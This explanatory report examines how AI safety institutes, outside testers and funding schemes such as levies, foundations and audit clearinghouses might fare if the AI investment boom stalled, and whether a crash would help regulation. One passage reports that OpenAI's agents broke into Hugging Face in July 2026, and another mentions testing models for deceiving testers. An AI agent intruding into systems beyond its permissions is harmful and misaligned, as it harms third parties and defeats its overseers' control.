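# How AI safety funding and institutions would fare if a state-backed AI boom stalled

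## The state-backed AI boom and the organisations that check its safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn enormous investment since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the money goes into data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips where companies train AI models and run them for customers, and into the electricity those buildings need. By late October 2026, five American companies (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's owner, Alphabet) had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported that month in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count is generous because it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. US power utilities plan to spend $1.4 trillion on electricity infrastructure between 2025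 and 2030, partly to serve data centres, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

A far smaller group of people tries to find out whether the resulting systems are dangerous, for example whether a model will help a stranger break into a power company's computers or deceive the people testing it. Their work depends on safety capacity, meaning the people, computing power, access to models and legal authority needed to find and reduce the risks of AI systems. Some of that capacity is in safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The American counterpart, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, was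 renamed CAISI in June 2025 and had become CAISSI by autumn 2026.

### What makes the boom state-backed

A state-backed AI boom is a rise in AI investment that governments support with money, guarantees, land, electricity, contracts or ownership stakes. Private companies still do most of the spending in the current boom, but governments on three continents now stand to gain or lose from its outcome.

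Ownership is the most direct form of state backing. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and by the following spring the stake was worth roughly $36 billion, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. Intel had not sought the investment, but the government had leverage through grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes board papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Fortune (2026) reported that the deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant to Intel. The government therefore gave up some of its power to hold Intel to conditions and gained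 a stake that is worth more when Intel's share price rises.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, counts thirty federal ownership deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, though some concern minerals and energy. President Trump has mused about a stake in Nvidia, the company whose chips dominate AI data centres. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a similar idea for OpenAI. Both ideas are still only talk, as far as has been reported. In the Gulf, governments invest through funds they control. MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, was one of the first four equity funders of Stargate, a data centre venture that OpenAI unveiled in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025).

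Loans are harder to recognise as support for AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Learn more about Loans* lists a loan of up to $3.26 billion to the power company AEP Texas, closed in July 2026, and gives its purpose as cheaper electricity and a stronger grid. Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, connects the loan to demand from data centres. In October the department made a conditional commitment to lend up to $5 billion to Constellation Energy, which plans to get nearly 1.1 gigawatts more from eight existing nuclear plants. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026), does not mention AI, but Sunil (2026), in *Trump administration offers Constellation Energy $5 billion loan to expand nuclear power*, notes that the plants supply Amazon, Google and Meta. Anyone adding up public support for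 AI therefore has to check who buys the power.

Tax breaks are similarly easy to overlook. The US tax law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it instead of over several years. A profitable company that buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips therefore pays much less tax now and more later, which is in effect an interest-free loan from the Treasury.

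Europe's main contribution is public computing. In July 2026 the European Union set out a €10 billion plan for seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites for advanced AI, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). That sum includes matching funds from member states, and the EU hopes to attract another €20 billion of private money, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion has actually been committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. Europe already has public supercomputers, including JUPITER, which is among the ten most powerful in the world. A second machine of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

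Governments also buy AI. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts for military AI to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), the London think tank Chatham House expects companies to seek more of this work if civilian money runs short. It describes China's AI sector as relying on a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital, spread across universities and smaller firms as well as the largest companies. China's national chip fund, whose largest shareholder is the finance ministry, gives an idea of the scale. Its third round started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

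### The sell-off of autumn 2026

By 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% from their record on 6 October, while the Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, had fallen 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6%. Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026), the Axios article that reports these figures, attributes the selloff to doubts that companies can keep spending at the current rate, tighter credit, a scandal at Nvidia, and midterm elections in which voters backed moratoriums on new data centres.

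Nvidia's fall is a poor gauge of the whole sector because part of it had to do with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 17 November and returned on 23 November, and the shares rose 30% that day (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). Two days later they were falling again.

On Friday 4 December, the latest trading day, Nvidia fell another 7.81% and the Nasdaq 2.37%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle, which rents out AI data centres, fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Part of the trouble again came from Nvidia itself, which was late with a quarterly filing. The rest came from OpenAI, whose revenue was running at about $50 billion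 a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. The deeper worry, in the words of Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), is whether AI can produce "enough profit and productivity" to justify all the chips and data centres.

The market was still above its November low. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December, close to the 24,315 it had fallen to on 5 November. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026) put that earlier level at about 12% below the October record. Not all AI companies' shares were falling. An index of chip shares dropped 6.4% on 4 December, but Anthropic, which had recently raised more than $93 billion in its first share sale, gained over 4% and hit a new high, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026) in the Chinese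 business daily 每日经济新闻.

None of this is yet a stall, if a stall means a sustained fall in AI investment. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and orders still looked strong in late November. Nvidia had just raised its 2027 revenue outlook, and Micron, which makes memory chips, had already sold three quarters of its 2027 capacity. But orders can lag behind investor sentiment, because tighter credit affects a company that builds data centres with borrowed money when it next has to borrow, which may be months after its shares have dropped.

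### Three kinds of stall

People who predict the end of the boom often have different events in mind. In December 2025, Chatham House saw two separate weaknesses: models had stopped improving much, and companies had no clear route to profit. The claim about models has not held up. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But doubts about profit did move the market on 4 December.

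Current evidence thus points most directly to a *funding stall*, in which the money dries up while AI keeps improving. This is also the most awkward kind of stall for safety. Existing models stay in use, researchers keep finding cheaper ways to make better ones, and models can do more and more dangerous things. Meanwhile, companies cut staff, donors who own AI shares get poorer, and finance ministries collect less tax. The stall would also bring some relief, since fewer of the largest models would be trained because they are so expensive, and safety institutes that lose recruits to AI companies' higher salaries would find hiring easier after layoffs. How far this would make up for the lost money is uncertain, and probably depends on whether an institute's budget is protected.

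A funding stall might also affect the US more than China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is "structurally less exposed" because it invests more in using AI in factories, logistics and public services, and less in frontier models for their own sake. If Lee is right, a Wall Street crash could shrink American safety teams while having much less effect on Chinese AI development.

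In a *technical stall*, AI stops improving, whatever happens to funding at first. Testers would have time to catch up. A test they wrote this year would still suit next year's models, and they could study one generation of systems properly before another replaced it. But much of the argument for safety budgets rests on what future systems may be able to do, and a legislature that sees no progress for two years may conclude that the danger was hype. Systems already in use would still need checking, including for misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

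A *political stall* begins when governments withdraw their support. The votes for data centre moratoriums are an early sign of how that could happen, and much of the public backing would be easy to withdraw. Most of the European gigafactory money is uncommitted, and the Energy Department can still decline to fund Constellation if the company fails to meet its conditions. The effect on safety work could go either way. Voters who distrust data centres may well want more inspection of AI, but the safety institutes sit inside the departments that promote the industry. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also accounts for seventeen of the thirty ownership deals that CFR counted, including Intel. If a later government loses interest in AI as an industrial project, it could close the testing centre along with the rest of the programme. Until then, the department has a financial interest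 in the success of AI companies, which is awkward for CAISI because it may have to publish bad news about them.

### Who pays for safety work

The money comes from governments, donors and AI companies, and they pay for different parts of safety capacity.

Governments usually fund safety work through appropriations, money that a legislature votes to a public body, usually for one year. These pay for safety institutes whose staff can work with secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. Only governments can supply legal authority, such as the power to demand documents or stop a product from going on sale. A government can be enthusiastic about AI without providing any of this. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in science, to come out of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027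 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A university group that studies AI risks could easily lose grant money while public spending on AI rises.

Donors, mostly foundations and rich individuals, pay for independent research organisations, university projects and the training of new researchers. These donors can move faster than a ministry and fund ideas that no company would, but they cannot make a company hand over a model. Some also hold shares in AI companies, so their giving depends on the market and sometimes on a lock-up, the period after a company's first public share sale during which insiders may not sell.

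AI companies pay for their own safety teams, which can examine a model before its release, study its inner workings and run large experiments on the company's chips. Outsiders find this kind of access the hardest to get. But the company decides what the team works on, and often what it may publish.

If the boom stalled, organisations could in principle buy back lost computing power when money returned, but a team that had scattered would take years to rebuild. Some buildings and power lines would become stranded assets, unable to earn back their cost because the demand they were built for never came or had disappeared.

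Safety work could be funded by an industry levy, a charge that companies must pay towards the cost of overseeing them. A levy makes the companies that create the risk pay for the checking, and it raises more money as they grow. It can also raise less when they shrink, and critics fear it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Government appropriations avoid that dependence on industry, but they leave a safety institute competing with hospitals and pensions for money in a bad year. A stall calls for counter-cyclical funding, which holds steady or rises when the industry shrinks. One candidate is an endowment, a fund invested so that its returns pay for work indefinitely, but it would have to be funded before the crash and kept out of AI shares.

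## Whether safety work should be paid for by the AI industry

AI companies already support much of the outside testing of their models, mostly in kind. They give testers free computing and access to unreleased models, and sometimes consult specialists. OpenAI says that since it launched GPT-4, outsiders have evaluated its models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, reviewed its test methods, and tried the models on tasks from their fields of expertise. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding such work in autumn 2026, despite doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the testers.

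For now, AI companies largely decide when to invite outside testers and how much to show them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, defends that freedom because the right timing and depth of a test, it argues, depend on the model, the risk and the tester's qualifications. People who want more testing disagree about who should pay for it. Some would charge AI companies, by law or through a shared fund, while others want taxpayers or donors with no stake in AI to pay.

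### The case for charging AI companies

Environmental law often makes the polluter pay, and advocates of industry fees argue that AI companies should likewise pay to control the risks they create. If taxpayers cover the cost of testing, a company can leave that cost out of its model's price, and people who never use the model help pay for the testing.

New York has put something like this into law. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department will have broad power to make and enforce rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and can charge fees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Large developers must pay "pro rata assessments" to fund the office, according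 to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Developers count as large if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

But a developer's revenue does not always match the risk it creates. A start-up with little income can train a dangerous model without counting as large. Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these are difficult to control after release, according to the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Somebody has to test those models too, and an American or British fee would be hard to collect from their makers. So even a strict polluter-pays rule would leave taxpayers or donors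 to fund part of the work.

Fees can also grow with the industry. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. By its figures, a top company would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Applied to the five largest American companies' $3 trillion of commitments, the same rate would bring in $1.5 billion, though spread over many years.

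Some tests need that sort of money. One tester wanted to find out whether a model could exploit zero-days, serious software flaws that nobody had yet published. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), his team would have to buy zero-days to test this responsibly. They can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

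Koivula and Tlaie's formula ties the fund's income to capital spending, which may be a poor guide to how much testing the world needs. In a funding stall, the fund could lose half its income and still have as many models to test. A charge per model would follow the workload more closely, but it would tempt companies to call a new model an update, and it might miss models that never go on sale. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some testers therefore want to start testing while a model is still in training.

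Another argument for involving the industry is that companies have the unreleased models, the records of what those models did, and many chips. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. METR (2026) estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as the attackers. Few charities could pay for many such investigations at full price.

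A government could, however. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a fully equipped US testing centre would cost $84 million a year. It budgeted computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, which is a little under $6 million, or about fourteen investigations the size of METR's. Most of the budget goes on people, so free computing matters less than it first appears.

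Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, since no budget can buy it if the developer refuses. But a law can require a company to give testers access without requiring it to pay them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already says developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators access free of charge. The shortage of expertise is also open to question. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the big cybersecurity and audit firms already have much of the necessary skill, but that no system requires companies to submit to them.

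### A foundation for the US standards agency

The *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let industry voluntarily supplement public money. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in April 2025 (Office of Representative Haley Stevens, *Rep. Haley Stevens (D-MI) Introduces Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Help NIST Lead*, 2025). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Senate version with senators from both parties.

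The bill would create a nonprofit foundation to support the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the US AI testing centre. Companies, philanthropies and individuals could give the foundation money or property, which it could spend on research, buildings and fellowships for visiting experts, or pass to NIST. NIST could contribute between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, and the foundation would have to draw up a plan for supporting itself within five years. Senator Coons's office points out that Congress has already authorised similar foundations for the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and the departments of agriculture and energy.

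The Institute for Progress backs the bill as one way of strengthening the testing centre, whose budget it put at $15 million. It sees the foundation as useful for recruitment schemes and partnerships with industry, which federal budgets are poorly suited to, but it expects appropriations to keep paying for the centre's core work. Gifts would therefore save taxpayers only part of the cost. A Congress looking for cuts might also use the gifts as an excuse to give the centre less, in which case private money would merely replace public money.

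The drafters clearly worried about donors' influence. The foundation would have to limit donors' say over how it uses their gifts, and its annual reports would list every donor and any conditions on the gifts. Commerce Department employees could not be voting members of the board. Board members and staff would have to stay out of any decision that affected their own finances or those of a relative or a business in which they had an interest.

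These rules still leave room for judgment. The bill asks for "appropriate limits" on donors' conditions rather than a ban, and says the board should include people from private companies and the investment community. If OpenAI offered to pay for fellows at the centre that tests OpenAI's models, the foundation's lawyers might refuse the gift, because the bylaws would have to avoid even the appearance of compromising a government agency. But they might also accept it if the money went into a general fellowship pool.

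The question may not come up soon. AIP's page *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* listed no action on the House bill after its introduction, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### The case for keeping the money apart

Critics of industry funding usually start with the example of financial auditing. In the early 2000s, the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and thousands of people lost jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed. Koivula and Tlaie cite this case as a warning about AI, along with research that found a systematic bias in auditing towards results that please management. When the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, consulted on AI accountability, commenters also worried that auditors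 could become captives of the companies that hire them. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing (NTIA 2024).

Koivula and Tlaie do not rule out industry money. Under their plan, an independent nonprofit would run a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors, so that no assessor would have a company as its client. They also want assessors to rotate between companies and to have a protected way to report interference.

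Even with a pooled fund, the companies would still have influence through their control over access to their models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI let outside testers freely publish what they found by testing GPT-5 on their own after its release. But testers who had access before the release had signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish their pre-release work. METR was able to publish its full report.

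The Hugging Face inquiry is an even clearer case, because METR took no payment for it. OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July 2026. This excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Some readers of the report complained that OpenAI had imposed tight restrictions and then taken credit for an independent inquiry, and suggested that the law should force companies to allow outside scrutiny after a serious incident. Such a law would address the restrictions directly, whereas changing who paid METR would not have affected them.

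Anthropic's founders and many of its employees plan to give away much of their wealth, some of it to AI safety groups. Critics fear how these donations will affect organisations that are supposed to keep watch on Anthropic. They argue that people fund work that makes sense to them, and that people who have spent years at an AI company will mostly favour technical research that fits with that company's plans. They expect groups that want to halt AI development to get little, and other groups to shift gradually towards the kind of work that attracts grants. They don't accuse the donors of bad faith, and they think this shift will happen without anyone ordering it.

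One reply is that Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with one another, and some of them want outsiders to be tougher on the industry. AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, raised $7.5 million, partly from such employees. The Decoder reported that its founder, Miles Brundage, says they "know where the bodies are buried". This counts against the crudest version of the critics' argument, but less against the version about halting development, because audits don't threaten an AI company's survival the way a shutdown would. One critic has proposed a fair test, which is to see whether groups that call for binding limits on AI grow more slowly than the field as a whole over five years.

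Safety staff can also have a personal stake in the boom. Some of the people best able to test AI models used to work for the companies that build them, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell their shares immediately. A tester whose savings are mostly OpenAI shares, or who would like a job there, has a reason to hope that OpenAI's models pass. This incentive might be stronger in a falling market, since a damaging report could push down shares that had already lost much of their value.

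Rules that keep testers away from companies in which they own shares can reduce this problem, but they also exclude some of the most knowledgeable people. Public funding does not remove the problem entirely, because the department that runs the US testing centre also negotiated the government's stake in Intel.

The last objection, that safety work funded by the industry loses income when the industry shrinks, matters most in a stall. It is true of Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05%, but less true of a pro rata charge like New York's, where the regulator normally works out what it needs and divides the bill. When one company fails, the others owe more. With so few companies over New York's threshold, the survivors could face steep increases just when they were short of cash, and they would no doubt lobby for a smaller office. Relying on appropriations would also be risky, because legislatures may cut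 them in a slump.

### The plan for an evaluation clearinghouse

Under a plan published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, the AI industry would pay for safety testing but not choose the testers. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh complain that claims about AI safety still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would sit between developers and auditors.

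AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support a group of private auditing firms. To take part, a firm would have to meet minimum standards for accreditation, and it would work under direct government oversight. When a model needed an audit, a clearinghouse would assign it to one of the accredited firms.

That last step is meant to stop companies from sounding out several auditors and picking the most lenient. A company that hires its own auditor doesn't even have to ask for leniency, because auditors know that a harsh report may lose them next year's contract. Under the clearinghouse plan, the company still pays, but someone else assigns the auditor's next job, so the auditor gains much less by pleasing the company it is examining.

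The fee is opt-in, though, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out. The plan can work only if membership brings a reward that companies badly want, or if customers, insurers or regulators come to insist on it. The August commentary in Fortune suggests insurance could help, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks and independent tests could provide one.

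A rival plan, proposed in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, relies more on competition. Government would set the safety results it wants and license a market of expert firms to check whether AI systems achieve them. AI companies would opt in to earn a trusted label and more certainty about their legal position. California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 813, in August 2026. It would require a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, according to Stan. Competition might produce better and cheaper tests, but if AI companies could choose among the licensed firms, they could look for a lenient one. The state would then have to inspect the firms' work and withdraw licences from those that were too lenient.

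Both plans need customers, and there are not many yet. Experts at a discussion reported in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* said industry demand for independent checks was still too weak and venture capitalists were hesitant to invest in the market. A stall could weaken demand further, since companies can easily cancel optional audits.

Garcia and Siegel Singh would not simply hand the testing to a federal agency, because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced such agencies' independence and expertise and opened them to more partisan influence. This worry is reasonable, but it also applies to their own proposal. A White House that could pressure an agency could presumably pressure a federal clearinghouse too, and it would find the power to choose who audits whom useful.

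### Independence from the payer's wishes and from the payer's fortunes

People arguing about "independent" testing often confuse two kinds of independence. A tester is independent of its payer's wishes if the payer cannot decide what it examines, concludes or publishes. It is independent of its payer's finances if it can continue at about the same scale when the payer has less money. The Enron scandal concerned the first kind, but a stall in the AI boom would mainly threaten bodies that lack the second.

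New York's new AI office will have much independence from its funders' control but little from their industry's finances. The law obliges AI companies to fund the office, so they cannot dismiss it or withhold payment because they dislike its findings. But its funders are all in one industry, and a deep enough slump would leave fewer of them to pay. A laboratory would be in the opposite position if an AI company paid it ten years' budget in advance but kept the right to approve every publication. The laboratory would survive the company's bankruptcy, but until then it could not publish anything the company disliked.

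The UK AISI shows that AI companies can influence a safety institute they don't fund. Taxpayers fund the institute, so its budget does not rise and fall directly with AI companies' profits. The institute argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to look for. But it has no legal right to access companies' models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and listed the missing legal powers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Public funding would not stop a company that disliked the institute's last report from withholding its next model.

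In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess how the government classifies advanced models. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI developers' money and have no stake in the result. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which buys AI from several of the same developers and may not welcome every finding about a system it already uses.

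A clearinghouse can protect auditors who displease a company, but its fees still come from AI companies, so its income could fall in a stall. A reserve built up in good years could help cover the shortfall. Appropriations need to come with a legal right of access.

### The facts in dispute

The choice between these arrangements turns on several questions of fact:

- Advocates of pooled fees expect auditors to be frank once companies no longer choose them, while critics expect control over access to go on softening the results.
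- Supporters of a levy on AI spending assume that the need for testing rises and falls with that spending, while a funding stall could leave more capable models to test and less money to test them with.
- Supporters of the EPIC Act expect gifts to add to public money, while sceptics expect Congress to cut appropriations once gifts arrive.
- Backers of opt-in schemes believe that customers, insurers or legal benefits will draw companies in, while the present weak demand suggests that many would stay out unless a law required them to join.
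- Defenders of donations from AI employees believe that those donors will support the industry's harsher critics, while opponents predict that the critics' funding will fall behind.
- People who want taxpayers to pay believe that legislatures will protect safety budgets in a bad year, while people who favour a compulsory fee think that a law binding companies to pay would hold up better.

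## Whether a crash would strengthen or weaken the case for regulating AI

Whether a legislature protects safety budgets during a crash will depend partly on what voters conclude from it. They may want tighter control if they decide that AI companies misled them, but if they decide that AI was mostly hype, they may see no reason to pay for testing it. People who worry about AI disagree about which reaction is more likely, and some of them see a crash as their best chance of getting AI regulated.

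### The hope that a crash would make restriction possible

Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would weaken AI companies politically as well as financially. Remmelt, a campaigner who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, expects executives short of cash to be too distracted to fight off a coordinated campaign. Remmelt also expects journalists who had admired the companies to turn against them, and the public to be furious about the wasted money and the harm done.

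Remmelt would rather campaign at that moment than wait for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to show the danger but not bad enough to be a catastrophe. Nobody can predict when one will come, and a really convincing one would mean the models could already do enormous damage. Even then, the industry might win political backing to build supposedly safer versions.

Much of the AI safety movement works inside institutions, advising companies and governments on how to develop powerful AI safely. Remmelt thinks this approach was failing well before any crash, and points out that OpenAI had closed its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. After a crash, the approach would work even less well, because the public would ridicule anyone who still talked about powerful AI. Lasting reform would need an alliance between civic groups that often oppose one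 another, and perhaps civil disobedience. Safety researchers have little experience of either, and some potential allies distrust them because they have worked with AI companies.

Remmelt does not expect the argument about dangerous future systems to win. The campaign would have to rely instead on the grievances of artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes. These groups might agree that companies should be liable for harm from their products, or should face limits on the data they can collect, without agreeing that AI could ever escape human control.

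Readers of the post objected, with good reason, that a slowdown would mostly hurt the companies that own data centres, because a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself, while an AI developer can cut its spending on training at short notice. They expected computing to become cheap, Google and the other giants to survive, and somebody to buy the developers that failed. Remmelt accepted much of this and also worried that researchers with cheap chips and no pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI.

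Remmelt's forecasts have also changed a lot. In comments under *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt first put the chance of a large, lasting fall in AI investment within five years at 80%, then at 90%, and by February 2025 at 40%. The April post, *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), belongs to a series with an instalment on mobilising for a crash in 2025, but no crash came that year.

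In May 2025 Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) lists three conditions, any two of which would count as a crash: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre sales below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. OpenAI's revenue is now about $50 billion a year, so Remmelt is almost certain to lose, but the conditions show how severe a crash he had in mind. The companies in this autumn's sell-off can still easily afford lobbyists, so nobody has yet seen how they would behave when truly weak.

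### A programme for Congress

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists laws to pass, which Remmelt's post does not. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, wants Congress to debate these measures before it needs them. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed American finance after the 2008 crash, as a warning. Congress put it together quickly, and the largest banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis.

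The programme's first step is to refuse to rescue AI companies, their suppliers or the financial firms that lent to them. In 2008 the federal government supplied trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and securities purchases. Without such help, an insolvent AI company would go to a bankruptcy court, which would oversee its sale or restructuring and decide which creditors got paid. Governments could buy some of the unused data centres cheaply and turn them into a public cloud.

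If the government helps a company after all, Ramzanali says, the public should get something in return, such as shares. Shares would be fairer to taxpayers than a gift, but they would give the government another reason to want AI companies to do well, as its stake in Intel already does.

The Justice Department could prosecute fraud without any new law, using existing statutes against securities fraud, false records and money laundering. After American savings and loan associations collapsed in the 1980s, its prosecutors charged about 1,000 people and won more than 800 convictions. But after the 2008 financial crisis, only one American banker, a mid-level one, went to prison.

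In March 2026 Ramzanali saw no evidence of criminal fraud in AI, though there was plenty of accounting to examine. Meta, for example, set up a separate company with an investment firm to borrow for a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, which kept the debt off Meta's books. Meta's auditor examined the arrangement closely and approved it. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody deliberately deceived investors, since losing their money on a bad investment is not a crime.

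The most radical measure is structural separation, which bans a company from owning businesses at two stages of an industry. Ramzanali's model is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Companies that develop AI could no longer own data centres, chip factories or power plants, though they could still rent computing. Alphabet would probably have to give up Google Cloud, Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers.

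The separation is meant to break a loop in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the investor's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise, other investors take them as a sign of demand, and one company's failure can pull down the rest. After a separation, AI companies would have to persuade more outsiders to fund them. That might well slow the training of the largest models, although Ramzanali proposes the separation to prevent another crash.

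Finally, Congress would create an agency to enforce rules on privacy, competition and transparency in digital markets. AI developers would have to treat customers alike and make their models work with other companies' systems. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities, which comes closest to safety policy because it would make it harder for a criminal group to rent thousands of chips anonymously.

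None of the paper's eight headings covers testing models for dangerous abilities. Ramzanali mentions that AI might cause a national security incident, but deliberately sticks to the consequences of over-investment. Congress could therefore enact the whole programme without giving the US testing centre more money or any right to see unreleased models. Congress could add testing to the new agency's duties, but someone would have to ask for that, and Remmelt expects the public to be laughing at the people most likely to ask by then.

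### The fear that a crash would discredit the warnings

In 2024, some supporters of AI safety were already worried that after a crash, people who had warned loudly about AI would be ridiculed as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. They expected new laws to be harder to pass for some years, just as donors had less to give. They thought this reaction would be irrational, since a halving of AI share prices is fairly weak evidence of how dangerous AI will be in the long run.

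In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects AI progress to survive a crash. Investors can't bet on AI being important in general. They can only buy particular companies, chips and buildings, and some of those bets contradict each other. For example, if a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, data centres that other countries built for their own use may lose money. Investors could sell heavily as such bets failed, and the press would declare the bubble over while the models kept improving.

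Advocates of AI policy are vulnerable to those headlines because they built their reputations on predicting that AI would advance faster than most people thought. They sent officials memos citing the most impressive test results and investment figures. Officials keep those memos, so when the investment figures fall, an official who never liked the policy has a reason to doubt everything else in them.

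Leicht expects a crash to hurt the case for laws against catastrophic risks too. Support for them is already weak, partly because neither the right nor the left is a natural supporter. As Leicht describes it, the right accepts that AI may progress quickly but dislikes regulation, while the left likes regulation but suspects that talk of rapid progress is Silicon Valley salesmanship. A crash would also encourage populists in both parties. Environmentalists, unions and copyright campaigners who lost earlier fights over AI would say the crash proved them right.

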